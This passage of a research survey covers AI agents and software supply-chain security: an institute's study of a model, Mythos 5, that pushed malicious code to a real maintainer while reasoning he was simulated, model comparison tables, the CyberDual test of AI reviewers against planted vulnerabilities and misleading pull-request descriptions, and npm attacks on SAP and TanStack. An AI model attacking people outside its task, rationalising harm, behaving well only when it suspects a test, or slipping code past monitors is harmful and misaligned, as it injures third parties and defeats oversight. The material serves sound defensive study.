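Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it tended to reason towards whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They identified 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain these arguments.

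All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding agents and that the maintainer's profile mentioned such tools, though many real developers use them. It sometimes took the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although 2026 was the actual year.

The simplest alternative explanation is an honest mistake, but that can't account for the replays, where the researchers had removed the labels that called people personas and the model continued anyway. In the original run, the exercise was full of simulated machines, and the model's own summaries contained those labels. A wrong label early in the task could have passed from one summary to the next without the model checking it again.

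The replays were simulations, which weakens them as evidence because a model could correctly suspect that it was not on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their main results on the incident because it expressed this suspicion too often. They consider the problem small for Mythos 5. They also relied on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

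Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have had one settled belief. What it said depended on whether someone asked, and its actions didn't follow from what it said. In one replay, it wrote in its reasoning that a GitHub discussion was "presumably staged" but that another user there was real.

The wording of the question also affected the results for other models. When the researchers asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they had said it would. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

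The model's beliefs made no difference to the danger for myNetwork's users, but they do affect how investigators read an agent's logs. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning gave an innocent explanation. A session log that calls the maintainer a test character could mislead someone investigating a malicious pull request in the same way.

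### Whether other models do the same

To find out whether the July incident was a one-off, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model was given a hacking exercise with a defined target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as an open-source maintainer. They also looked at the reasons models gave in runs where they did not try this.

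| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
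| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met an obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. It might attack more often where it meets fewer obstacles. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since three-quarters of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32 percent is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

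Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently when it doesn't, so Järviniemi and colleagues decline to credit the improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on this point.

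UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute says it will now require a specific justification for giving test agents internet access and will monitor the agents as they work. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR, which evaluates AI models, for independent review.

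## How well AI reviewers catch planted vulnerabilities

An AI reviewer is an AI system that inspects a proposed change and approves, rejects or repairs it. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three AI reviewers inspect 1,088 working attacks that AI agents had hidden in real open-source code. The reviewers caught between 85 and 91 percent. They did worse when the attacker had spread a defect over a project's real history, and different reviewers often missed the same attacks.

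### What an AI reviewer reads and what it can change

An AI reviewer starts with the changed lines and the pull request's description, then looks up other code it needs. An earlier version of GitHub's Copilot reviewer had tools for listing folders, searching files and reading code, according to GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*. The current version analyses the whole repository for context, so in the date library it might find the other file that relied on the old, faulty condition. However, GitHub says Copilot skips some files, including those that list a project's dependencies. A project therefore needs another check for new or changed packages.

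Some AI reviewers can also run code. Yang and colleagues gave each reviewer they tested a command line on an isolated machine, so it could build the project, run its tests and write new ones.

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents examine a change at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks each suspected problem against the code's actual behavior to filter out false alarms. A review takes 20 minutes on average and typically costs $15 to $25.

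Anthropic's service comments on pull requests but neither approves nor blocks them. Developers who run a review on their own machine can also tell it to apply its fixes. Copilot's reviewer can pass its suggestions to Copilot's cloud agent, which opens a new pull request with the fixes. GitHub is also previewing a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the approvals a project requires. If a project turns it on and requires only one approval, an attacker's change that Copilot approves may not need a person's approval.

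Much of what the reviewer reads comes from whoever wrote the change. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls the proposed code, the title and description, and any comments, documentation and tests that the pull request adds or changes. The reviewer can't ignore this material, because most of it is what the project wants reviewed. Copilot also reads a project's review instructions from the proposed branch, which lets developers try out new instructions before merging them but also lets a pull request change the instructions for its own review. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that attacker-written material can mislead deployed coding agents.

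A pull request's description can change whether an AI reviewer approves the code. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on about 1,000 pull requests that put known vulnerabilities back into open-source projects, presenting the same code with different misleading descriptions. One kind of description worked best against GLM-5, a mid-ranking model in the test. When the changes GLM-5 approved with that description came with other descriptions instead, it rejected more than 80 percent of them. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were the hardest to mislead. The benchmark includes only pull requests that at least one of two small models had wrongly approved, so reviewers would probably do better on a random sample.

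### AI attackers against AI reviewers

Yang and colleagues ran their test on 14 C and C++ libraries, including curl and xz. In these languages, a mistake can make a program read or write memory it shouldn't, which attackers can sometimes exploit to steal data or take over the program.

Six models acted as attackers: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6-Sol, Grok 4.7, and two models that anyone can download, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Each had to plant a memory error and write a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the error. Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol also reviewed the changes. They received each change without the proof of concept and had to repair any exploitable memory error they found.

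The attackers worked in three setups. In the "task only" setup, the attacker received a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. In the "fix in hand" setup, it also saw the project's real solution. In the "maintenance window" setup, it received 50 to 199 of the project's recent commits, and the researchers asked it to spread the error over at least two of them. The reviewer then saw the whole series of commits.

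A separate program scored each match by running the proof of concept on three versions of the code, so neither agent could improve its score by misreporting what it had done. An attack was valid only if the proof of concept crashed the version with the attack but not the version without it. If it also crashed the reviewer's final version, the attack had survived, even if the reviewer had rejected the change.

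The researchers used two measures:

- Catch rate = attacks the reviewer stopped ÷ valid attacks it reviewed
- Attack success rate = attacks that still worked after review ÷ attack slots

A slot is one opportunity to attack, and it counts even if the attacker refuses the task or submits an exploit that doesn't work. GLM 5.3, running in Claude Code, had 207 slots against Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, excluding three attacks that Sonnet 5 refused to review. The exploit still worked after review in 36 slots, an attack success rate of 17 percent. Only 165 slots held a valid attack, so Sonnet 5 missed 22 percent of valid attacks, for a catch rate of 78 percent. The catch rate is more useful for choosing a reviewer, because the attack success rate also depends on how often the attacker fails or refuses.

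Sonnet 5 caught 85 percent of all valid attacks, Opus 4.8 88 percent, and GPT-6-Sol 91 percent. The table shows the share each reviewer missed.

| Setup | Valid attacks | Sonnet 5 missed | Opus 4.8 missed | GPT-6-Sol missed | Got past all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Fix in hand | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| Maintenance window | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |
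| All | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 28 |

The attacks that survived resembled ordinary maintenance. In the maintenance windows, about one in six slots ended with a working exploit after review.

The setups used different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference between their results. To isolate the effect of the surrounding history, the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the same 143 window attacks in two forms. It caught 80 percent when given the full history and 90 percent when given only the altered commits and those that depended on them. The final code was identical in both forms, so the extra commits made the attacks harder to find.

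An earlier test with a smaller model found a much larger effect. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested three review tools on 208 attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. When 24 harmless changes accompanied an attack, the tools detected 50 to 60 percent of attacks when reviewing one change at a time, but only 16 to 22 percent when reviewing all the changes together. Both results favour reviewing each pull request as it arrives over reviewing a month's work just before a release.

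GLM 5.3 produced 13 of the 28 attacks that got past all three reviewers. It had twice as many attack slots as any other model because it ran in both Claude Code and Codex, but that explains only part of its lead. Its advantage was clear against Sonnet 5 as a reviewer but not statistically significant against the other two reviewers. GLM 5.3 almost never refused to attack. As an attacker, Sonnet 5 refused in 22 percent of its slots but still succeeded about as often overall as GPT-6-Sol.

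### Shared errors

A project might expect three reviewers to let almost nothing through. If their errors were independent, the chance that all three missed a window attack would be the product of their miss rates:

0.244 × 0.171 × 0.194 = 0.0081

That is about 0.8 percent, or three or four of the 427 attacks. Actually, 17 (4.0 percent) got past all three, about five times as many.

Multiplying the rates works only if the reviewers' errors are independent, but some attacks are harder for every reviewer. Opus 4.8 missed 73 window attacks, and the other two reviewers both missed the same 17 of those, or 23 percent. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed only about 5 percent.

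Adding reviewers still helped a great deal. Opus 4.8 alone let 73 window attacks through, compared with 17 for all three reviewers together. But a project that multiplies miss rates to decide whether to pay for a fourth reviewer will overestimate the benefit. It would learn more by testing the new reviewer on attacks its current reviewers have missed.

The reviewers' errors overlapped even more when the attacker had seen the real fix. Of the 312 attacks, 11 got past all three reviewers, compared with about 0.3 expected if their errors had been independent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, both from Anthropic, missed mostly the same attacks in this setup, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap). In maintenance windows, no pair of reviewers scored above 0.24.

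*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same developer or were individually more accurate. If code review follows the same pattern, the vulnerabilities that AI reviewers miss may overlap more as the reviewers improve.

Adding a reviewer from a second vendor can help. GPT-6-Sol caught 69 percent of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. This is well below the 91 percent it usually catches, because the attacks Sonnet 5 missed were harder than average.

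No vendor was best everywhere. Yang and colleagues also tested Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol on the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, where Sonnet 5 caught 93 of 106 valid attacks and GPT-6-Sol caught 85. Of the 32 window attacks there, Sonnet 5 missed 10, GPT-6-Sol missed 16, and both missed the same seven. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about five, so the overlap was only slightly greater than chance, although the numbers are small.

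### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a reviewer misses a share m of attacks, and each attempt has the same independent chance, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − m)^k

| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (three reviewers with independent errors) | 0.8% | 8% | 33% |
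| 4.0% (the three reviewers' actual result) | 4.0% | 33% | 87% |
| 17.1% (Opus 4.8 alone) | 17.1% | 85% | More than 99% |

These figures would exaggerate the danger to a project that blocks an account after its first malicious pull request. They are more realistic for an attacker who tries once on each of 50 projects and needs only one attempt to succeed. The real chance of success could also be higher, because an attacker can easily test changes against an automated reviewer before submitting them, whereas the attackers in this test got no feedback from the reviewers.

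### Approving the attack or repairing the wrong code

When a Claude reviewer missed an attack, it usually approved the change and left the code as it was. When GPT-6-Sol missed one, it usually rejected the change but then edited code unrelated to the planted error, so the exploit still worked.

| Reviewer | Attacks missed | Left the code unchanged | Repaired the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 154 | 125 | 29 |
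| Opus 4.8 | 118 | 98 | 20 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100 | 21 | 79 |

The reviewer sometimes looked at the code containing the attack and still approved it. In 37 of Sonnet 5's 125 cases, its report named a function that contained the attack but described that function as safe. In three others, it flagged the right place but left the code unchanged.

A wrong repair can mislead a maintainer more than an approval does, because the project's records show that the reviewer found a problem and fixed it. The repair does harm only if the project merges the repaired version. GPT-6-Sol missed 83 window attacks but left the code unchanged in only 12 of them, so a project that refused every change GPT-6-Sol rejected would have merged at most 12 of those attacks. It would also have thrown out the honest commits in the rejected windows, so someone would have had to work out which ones to keep.

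Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 malicious pull requests but identified the real vulnerability in only 16. One change let users reach other projects' data, but CodeRabbit instead objected to an unrelated problem with how a page displayed secrets. If the author had fixed that problem and resubmitted, the serious flaw would have remained. CodeRabbit identified none of the seven vulnerabilities that a reviewer could confirm only by reading files outside the change.

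Chen and colleagues also built their own reviewer, PRGuard, which proposes a specific vulnerability and then checks it against the code before reaching a verdict. Using a DeepSeek model, it blocked 22 of the 31 pull requests and identified the vulnerability in 22. The extra step barely changed how many attacks the tool blocked, but it gave maintainers a better idea of what to fix.

### Proposed defences

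Yang and colleagues propose five defences based on the failures, but they have not tested any of them. One is to add a reviewer from a second vendor. Another is to make the reviewer read every changed line, which a project could enforce by checking the reviewer's log before accepting its verdict. In more than a third of the window attacks that Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol missed, the reviewer had opened none of the lines containing the attack.

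They also recommend that the reviewer test the changed code with its own input. Sonnet 5 wrote no such input in 60 percent of its misses, compared with 27 percent of its catches. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 52 and 15 percent. This doesn't prove that writing tests leads to catches, because a reviewer that already suspects some code is more likely to test it. The project's existing tests were a poor substitute. The reviewers ran them more often when they missed the attack than when they caught it, and in most of those misses the tests passed.

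The remaining two defences are to check that a fix copied from elsewhere is complete and still includes its tests, and to check every rewritten comment against the code. A maintainer can do both by hand. The researchers have kept all the attacks, so they could measure each defence by adding it and rerunning the reviews.

### What the test leaves out

CyberDual covers only memory errors in C and C++. The reviewers knew to look for them and could often confirm a suspicion by crashing the program. A missing permission check in a web application usually causes no crash, so catch rates for that kind of flaw could be quite different.

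Mistakes that nobody planted can also be hard for an AI reviewer to recognize. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested newer Claude models on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. The researchers labelled 55 of them wrong, even though they passed the original tests. Opus 5.5, a newer model than any of CyberDual's reviewers, accepted 25 of the 55 at its high effort setting and 37 at its low one. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 patches the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

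No humans took part in CyberDual's reviews. A maintainer might catch an attack that the AI reviewer missed, or might read less carefully because the AI reviewer had already approved the change.

The researchers also told the attacker models that they were taking part in an authorized benchmark. Some models might refuse more often if a real attacker gave them the same task, although a criminal could use a model that rarely refuses. The reviewers also had information that this was a benchmark, and may have checked the code more carefully than they would in ordinary use.

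CyberDual's scoring program didn't check that repaired code still worked, so a reviewer could get credit for a catch by removing the feature that contained the attack. The catch rates may therefore overstate how often reviewers produced usable code. CyberDual also didn't measure how often reviewers rejected harmless changes.

### False alarms

A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer that rejected every pull request would catch every attack. Chen and colleagues measured both rates for PRGuard, using 63 malicious pull requests and 50 harmless ones.

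| Model used by PRGuard | Malicious changes blocked | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 (68%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 (78%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Attacks are rare, so even a false alarm rate of 8 percent would cause a lot of extra work. Suppose a large organization receives 10,000 pull requests and ten are malicious. At the DeepSeek version's rates, PRGuard would block about eight of the ten, along with about 800 harmless ones. Only one blocked pull request in a hundred would be an attack, and maintainers might soon override the reviewer without reading its reasons. A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about ten false alarms, and nearly half of the blocked pull requests would be attacks.

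The false-alarm rate on everyday changes may be lower than 8 percent. The harmless pull requests in this test were corrected versions of the malicious ones, so they touched security-sensitive code and were easy to confuse with attacks. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six harmless changes it reviewed, but six is too few to estimate a rate.

Higher reviewing effort doesn't necessarily produce more false alarms. Shen and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 rejected 2 of 35 correct patches at every effort setting, but caught more incorrect ones at higher effort. Almost all of that improvement came between low and medium effort. Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, rejected 2 correct patches at low effort, 7 at medium and 4 at high.

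Anthropic, which sells an AI reviewer, reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its engineers marked less than 1 percent of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure isn't comparable with PRGuard's 8 percent, which is a share of harmless pull requests rather than of findings. The true share of incorrect findings may also be higher, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

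Datadog, which scans all pull requests to its own repositories for malicious code, wrote in 2025 that its scanner had caught every malicious commit linked to the known npm compromises in its collection. Those attacks had already been discovered, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner catches attacks nobody has noticed. Datadog added that a tool working at this scale needs an extremely low false alarm rate.

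## How a merged change becomes a published package

A merged change reaches a package's users only after someone builds the package and uploads it to a registry. Many projects automate both steps with a release workflow, a CI workflow that publishes new versions. An attacker who can change that workflow may be able to publish a malicious package without getting anything merged.

### Publishing without a stored token

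For years, release workflows logged in to the registry with a long-lived token, which a thief could use until someone revoked it. npm, PyPI and other registries now offer an alternative called trusted publishing. The maintainers tell the registry which workflow may publish a package, and the workflow proves its identity each time it runs.

Suppose the date library publishes this way on npm. After a maintainer merges the 29 February fix, the release takes five steps:

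1. GitHub starts the release workflow, because the workflow's file lists a change to the default branch as a trigger.
2. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow file the job comes from.
3. The workflow sends this token to npm, which compares it with the package's settings.
4. If they match, npm gives the workflow a right to publish this one package. The right soon expires.
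5. The workflow uploads the package. npm scans it for malware and then lets people install it.

According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, a maintainer setting up trusted publishing must enter the repository's owner, its name and the workflow's filename. The maintainer can also specify a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can require a person to approve a job before it runs. The form has no field for the branch, and the filename doesn't show what the workflow does.

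Someone who can edit a release workflow may therefore be able to publish the package. Each branch of a repository can contain its own version of the workflow file. If someone with write access changes the file on a side branch and GitHub runs it, the identity token still shows the expected repository and filename, so npm allows the workflow to publish. A maintainer who lets a coding agent push branches and change workflow files may unknowingly be letting it publish packages too.

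GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) states that these short-lived credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". (OIDC, or OpenID Connect, is the standard behind the identity check.) In April and May 2026, attackers extracted such credentials from two projects' workflows and used them to publish malware. A credential that expires quickly is useless to someone who finds it in an old log, but an attacker who controls the running job can use it immediately.

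### The attack on SAP's packages

On 29 April 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of four open-source packages from SAP, a business software company. Three of them, @cap-js/sqlite, @cap-js/postgres and @cap-js/db-service, connect applications to databases. They share a repository and used trusted publishing. The fourth, a build tool called mbt, has its own repository and used a long-lived token. Phoenix Security put the four packages' combined downloads at about 572,000 a week.

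The malware ran during installation and stole credentials. It encrypted them and stored them in public repositories that it created under its victims' GitHub accounts. The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026) reported more than 1,100 of these repositories.

No single account covers the whole day, so the timeline below combines Phoenix Security's report and SAP's *FAQ MiniShai Hulud npm Developer Package* (2026) with four accounts from security companies: Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP*, SafeDep's *Mini Shai Hulud and SAP Compromise*, Onapsis' *SAP CAP Mini Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack* and Raj and Plate's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026).

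| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:55 | A malicious version of mbt appears on npm |
| 11:23 | Someone pushes a commit under the name "claude" to a side branch of the database packages' repository. It changes the release workflow and deletes the workflow that runs the tests |
| 11:25 | A malicious version of @cap-js/sqlite appears |
| 11:33 | The security company Socket detects it |
| 12:12 | Another "claude" commit removes the step that extracted the publishing credential and adds files that start the malware when someone opens the project |
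| 12:14 | Malicious versions of @cap-js/postgres and @cap-js/db-service appear |
| 12:20 | Socket detects both |
| 13:33 | An SAP engineer opens emergency pull requests to replace the malicious versions |
| 13:46 | Clean versions of the three database packages appear |
| 14:02 | An SAP engineer explains the cause in a public pull request |
| About 16:15 | A clean version of mbt appears |
| 19:30 | SAP issues a security note to customers |

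The sources disagree about when the last two malicious packages appeared. Raj and Plate give 13:50, which is after SAP had begun replacing them. *Mini Shai-Hulud Targets SAP npm Packages* (Harel, 2026) gives 11:25. SafeDep and Onapsis both give 12:14:00, which is more likely to come from the registry's records because it is precise to the second.

Investigators also haven't fully explained how the attacker got permission to publish each package. SafeDep found only one recorded run of the release workflow that day, at 12:13, 48 minutes after the first malicious database package appeared. SafeDep suggests that an earlier run went unnoticed or that the attacker already had credentials from somewhere else. The commit at 11:23 supports the idea of an earlier run. But SafeDep saw the altered workflow extract a credential that was valid only for @cap-js/sqlite, which can't explain how the attacker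 published the other two packages.

### Who pushed the "claude" commits

Mend writes that the malware found the Claude Code integration with GitHub on an infected developer's machine and used its access to push the commits. If this is right, a hijacked coding agent led directly to a malicious release. Mend's main evidence is the name and email address on the commits, but anyone can set those to anything, and Mend notes that the commits were unsigned.

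SafeDep's evidence suggests a simpler explanation. GitHub recorded the push that started the 12:13 run under a real SAP developer's account, which SafeDep concludes the attacker had taken over. A push through the Claude GitHub App should have appeared under the app's own identity. Harel calls the "claude" identity spoofed. Raj and Plate found that the malware also put this name on its commits in other victims' repositories, so the name is poor evidence that a particular victim used Claude.

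SAP's public statements don't mention an AI agent. In an explanation quoted by Phoenix Security, the SAP engineer said an "unauthorized actor" pushed malicious commits and took over the release workflow. The engineer added that the attacker could publish because the workflow allowed it "without any manual approval gate".

These records can't rule out that an agent was involved, because an agent on a developer's machine can push with the developer's login. But Claude Code normally leaves the developer as the author and adds Claude as a co-author, which doesn't match these commits. The evidence does show that someone used a developer's account to change the release workflow, and that a malicious package appeared two minutes later. Nobody has shown how the attacker got into the account. Mend thinks the developer had probably installed an infected package earlier, since the malware contained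 a check for this specific repository.

Accounts differ on how mbt's token was stolen. Harel reports that build logs at CircleCI, another CI service, show a draft pull request that started builds with access to the token. The pull request's author closed it within minutes. SafeDep regards the method as unknown, as do Raj and Plate. Phoenix Security attributes all four packages to mbt's npm account, but the registry entry that Raj and Plate reproduce lists GitHub's automation as the publisher of the database packages.

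### Adding a person's approval

SafeDep, like Raj and Plate, blames the database packages' npm settings, which they say trusted every workflow in the repository. They recommend entering the exact workflow file in those settings. This wouldn't have been enough, because the attacker edited the file that SAP would have entered. Raj and Plate also recommend entering the branch, but npm's form has no field for it. SafeDep noted in June that npm ties trust to the repository and filename, not the branch.

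SAP's own fix was more effective. According to Phoenix Security, publishing now goes through a GitHub environment that requires a person's approval. A changed workflow can still start, but it can't publish until someone approves it.

npm has since added an approval step of its own, which works even if an attacker controls the project's workflows. In staged publishing, which GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced in May, the workflow uploads the package to a queue, and a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it. The workflow's identity token doesn't work for the approval.

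Staged publishing became the default for new trusted publishing settings on 3 September, and maintainers must now opt in to direct publishing, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Settings from before 20 May still allow direct publishing, so staged publishing doesn't protect older projects until a maintainer changes their settings. GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that, from around January 2027, long-lived tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can no longer be used to publish directly.

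The approval takes time on every release, and a small project may have only one person who can give it. It works best against unexpected releases. A maintainer who found @cap-js/sqlite 2.2.2 in the queue without having started a release would have had good reason to reject it. If an agent had hidden a backdoor in the date library's 29 February fix and a maintainer had merged it, the release would look routine, and the same maintainer would probably approve it.

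### What a provenance attestation records

When a workflow publishes to npm through trusted publishing, npm's software normally creates a provenance attestation automatically, which is a signed statement linking the package's hash to the repository, the workflow and the service that ran the build. The workflow uses its identity token to get a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, the project behind gitsign, and signs the attestation with a temporary key. No developer signs the attestation, so the signature is only as trustworthy as the workflow.

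Someone who installs the date library can use the attestation to check that the package is the one the workflow signed, and that it came from the library's real repository and usual release workflow. The attestation doesn't show whether the code is safe or whether a maintainer wanted the release.

In the SAP attack, SafeDep found no attestations in the registry for the malicious version of @cap-js/sqlite, 2.2.2. The legitimate 2.2.1 had two, one for the upload and one for the build. The attacker had extracted a publishing credential and uploaded the package directly, skipping the normal release steps. Mend calls the missing attestation the clearest forensic sign of the attack.

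Raj and Plate write that the malicious packages did have provenance attestations. But the record they print as evidence shows that the upload used trusted publishing, not that the packages had attestations, so SafeDep's direct check is more convincing.

npm accepted the package anyway, because attestations are optional and publishers can turn them off. The missing attestation could have protected only users whose own tools rejected a version without one. Such a rule would also have been useless for mbt, whose earlier versions had no attestations either.

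### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Two weeks later, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. All 84 versions had valid attestations. One of the packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

The SLSA project's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how this happened. One TanStack workflow ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the project's own permissions. The attacker's code used those permissions to alter a cache of downloaded files that the project's workflows shared. When the release workflow later loaded the cache, it ran the attacker's code, which took the identity token from the machine's memory and published the packages. The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who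 checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for judging how far to trust a build. Its build levels set requirements for the provenance and for the system that produces it.

| Build level | Requirement | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The package has a record of how someone built it | Confusion about which source or process produced a package |
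| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | An impostor who claims that a package came from someone else's repository |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | One build that tampers with another or signs a false record |

The SLSA project says the TanStack packages did not meet SLSA level 3, although several reports said they did. It argues that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and that a level 3 system would have prevented both the shared cache and the theft of the signing identity. GitHub projects can reach level 3 by building through a shared workflow that individual developers can't edit, but then everyone has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

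In June, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with other workflows. It also changed its standard download step to refuse outsiders' code in the situations attackers most often exploit, as it explained in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*.

Even a SLSA level 3 build would not have stopped the keyv and cacheable worm in August, because the malware was already in the source. SLSA has separate levels for source code, with records of whether a project's merge rules were active, whether someone reviewed each change and which accounts took part. A user who also requires these records can reject a package whose source skipped review, but a malicious change that a reviewer had approved would still pass this check.

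An independent rebuild can catch tampering that happened during the build. Someone else builds the package from the same source on their own machines and compares the result with the published one. In the TanStack case the two would have differed, because the attacker had altered the build and left the source alone. The comparison works only if the same source always produces an identical package. It also can't catch malicious source, because the rebuild would produce the same malicious package.

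A simpler warning sign in TanStack's workflow logs was that both runs that published malicious packages had failed. A test had found a problem, but the attacker's code uploaded the packages before the runs ended. An alert for any package published during a failed run could have revealed the attack within minutes.

### How a bad release reaches other projects

Most projects accept a range of versions for each package they depend on, so that they get bug fixes automatically. npm versions have three numbers. By convention, a change in the first number means that the new version may break existing programs, and a range beginning with a caret accepts everything before that point. The range ^2.10.0, for example, accepts any version v for which

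2.10.0 ≤ v < 3.0.0

The malicious @cap-js/sqlite depended on @cap-js/db-service with exactly this range. The malicious version of @cap-js/db-service was 2.10.1, so a fresh installation could fetch it even though the developer had never listed that package. A range can also exclude a malicious version by accident, as ^5.0.0 does with keyv 6.0.0, the first malicious version of keyv.

A lock file prevents these surprises by recording the exact version of every package a project uses, including those that other packages bring in. The project keeps installing those versions until someone updates the file. SAP advised its users to pin exact versions, but pinning only the packages a developer chose directly leaves the rest free to change, as @cap-js/db-service did here.

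Projects still have to update their dependencies eventually, and many let Dependabot open a pull request for each new version. If a project's workflows install the new version to test it, malware in the package can run and steal the workflow's secrets before anyone reviews the pull request.

### Waiting before an update

A cooldown delays the use of a new version in the hope that someone will find any malware first. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited at least three days by default before proposing a new version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* argues that people usually catch a malicious version of a popular package within hours.

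The SAP attack fits that pattern. Socket detected each of the four malicious packages within eight minutes. Clean versions of the database packages followed in 1.5 to 2.5 hours, and a clean version of mbt in a little over six. TanStack marked its malicious versions as unsafe within the hour, according to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* (2026). A project that waited three days before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious releases in both attacks.

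Dependabot's waiting period doesn't cover packages that a developer installs by hand, so the package manager needs its own. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv among the package managers that added one in 2025 and 2026. Renovate, another update bot, introduced a waiting period in 2019, before these attacks, because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it.

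Willison (2026), a software developer, calls waiting periods probably the best current defence but points out that they rely on somebody else spotting the attack. If everyone waited and only victims could discover malware, the delay would achieve nothing. This objection is weaker because security companies scan new packages as they appear, without needing anyone to install them first.

Waiting offers much less protection against a subtle backdoor, because a few altered lines in a date library are harder to notice than malware that steals credentials from every machine it reaches. A developer discovered the backdoor in xz Utils about five weeks after the first release that contained it, so a three-day wait would have made no difference.

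### Scanning at the registry

npm now tries to catch malware before anyone can install it. As GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced on 28 July, npm scans each new version and then publishes it, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. This typically delays a release by about five minutes.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but notes that GitHub has published no catch rate or false alarm rate. In April, GitHub had said that it already scanned every npm version and had a person confirm each detection before it acted, because a false alarm rate of just 1 percent would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware doubts that people could review so many packages in five minutes and suspects that npm now blocks some automatically. A person could still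 be confirming each detection if npm releases ordinary packages after five minutes and holds suspicious ones for longer.

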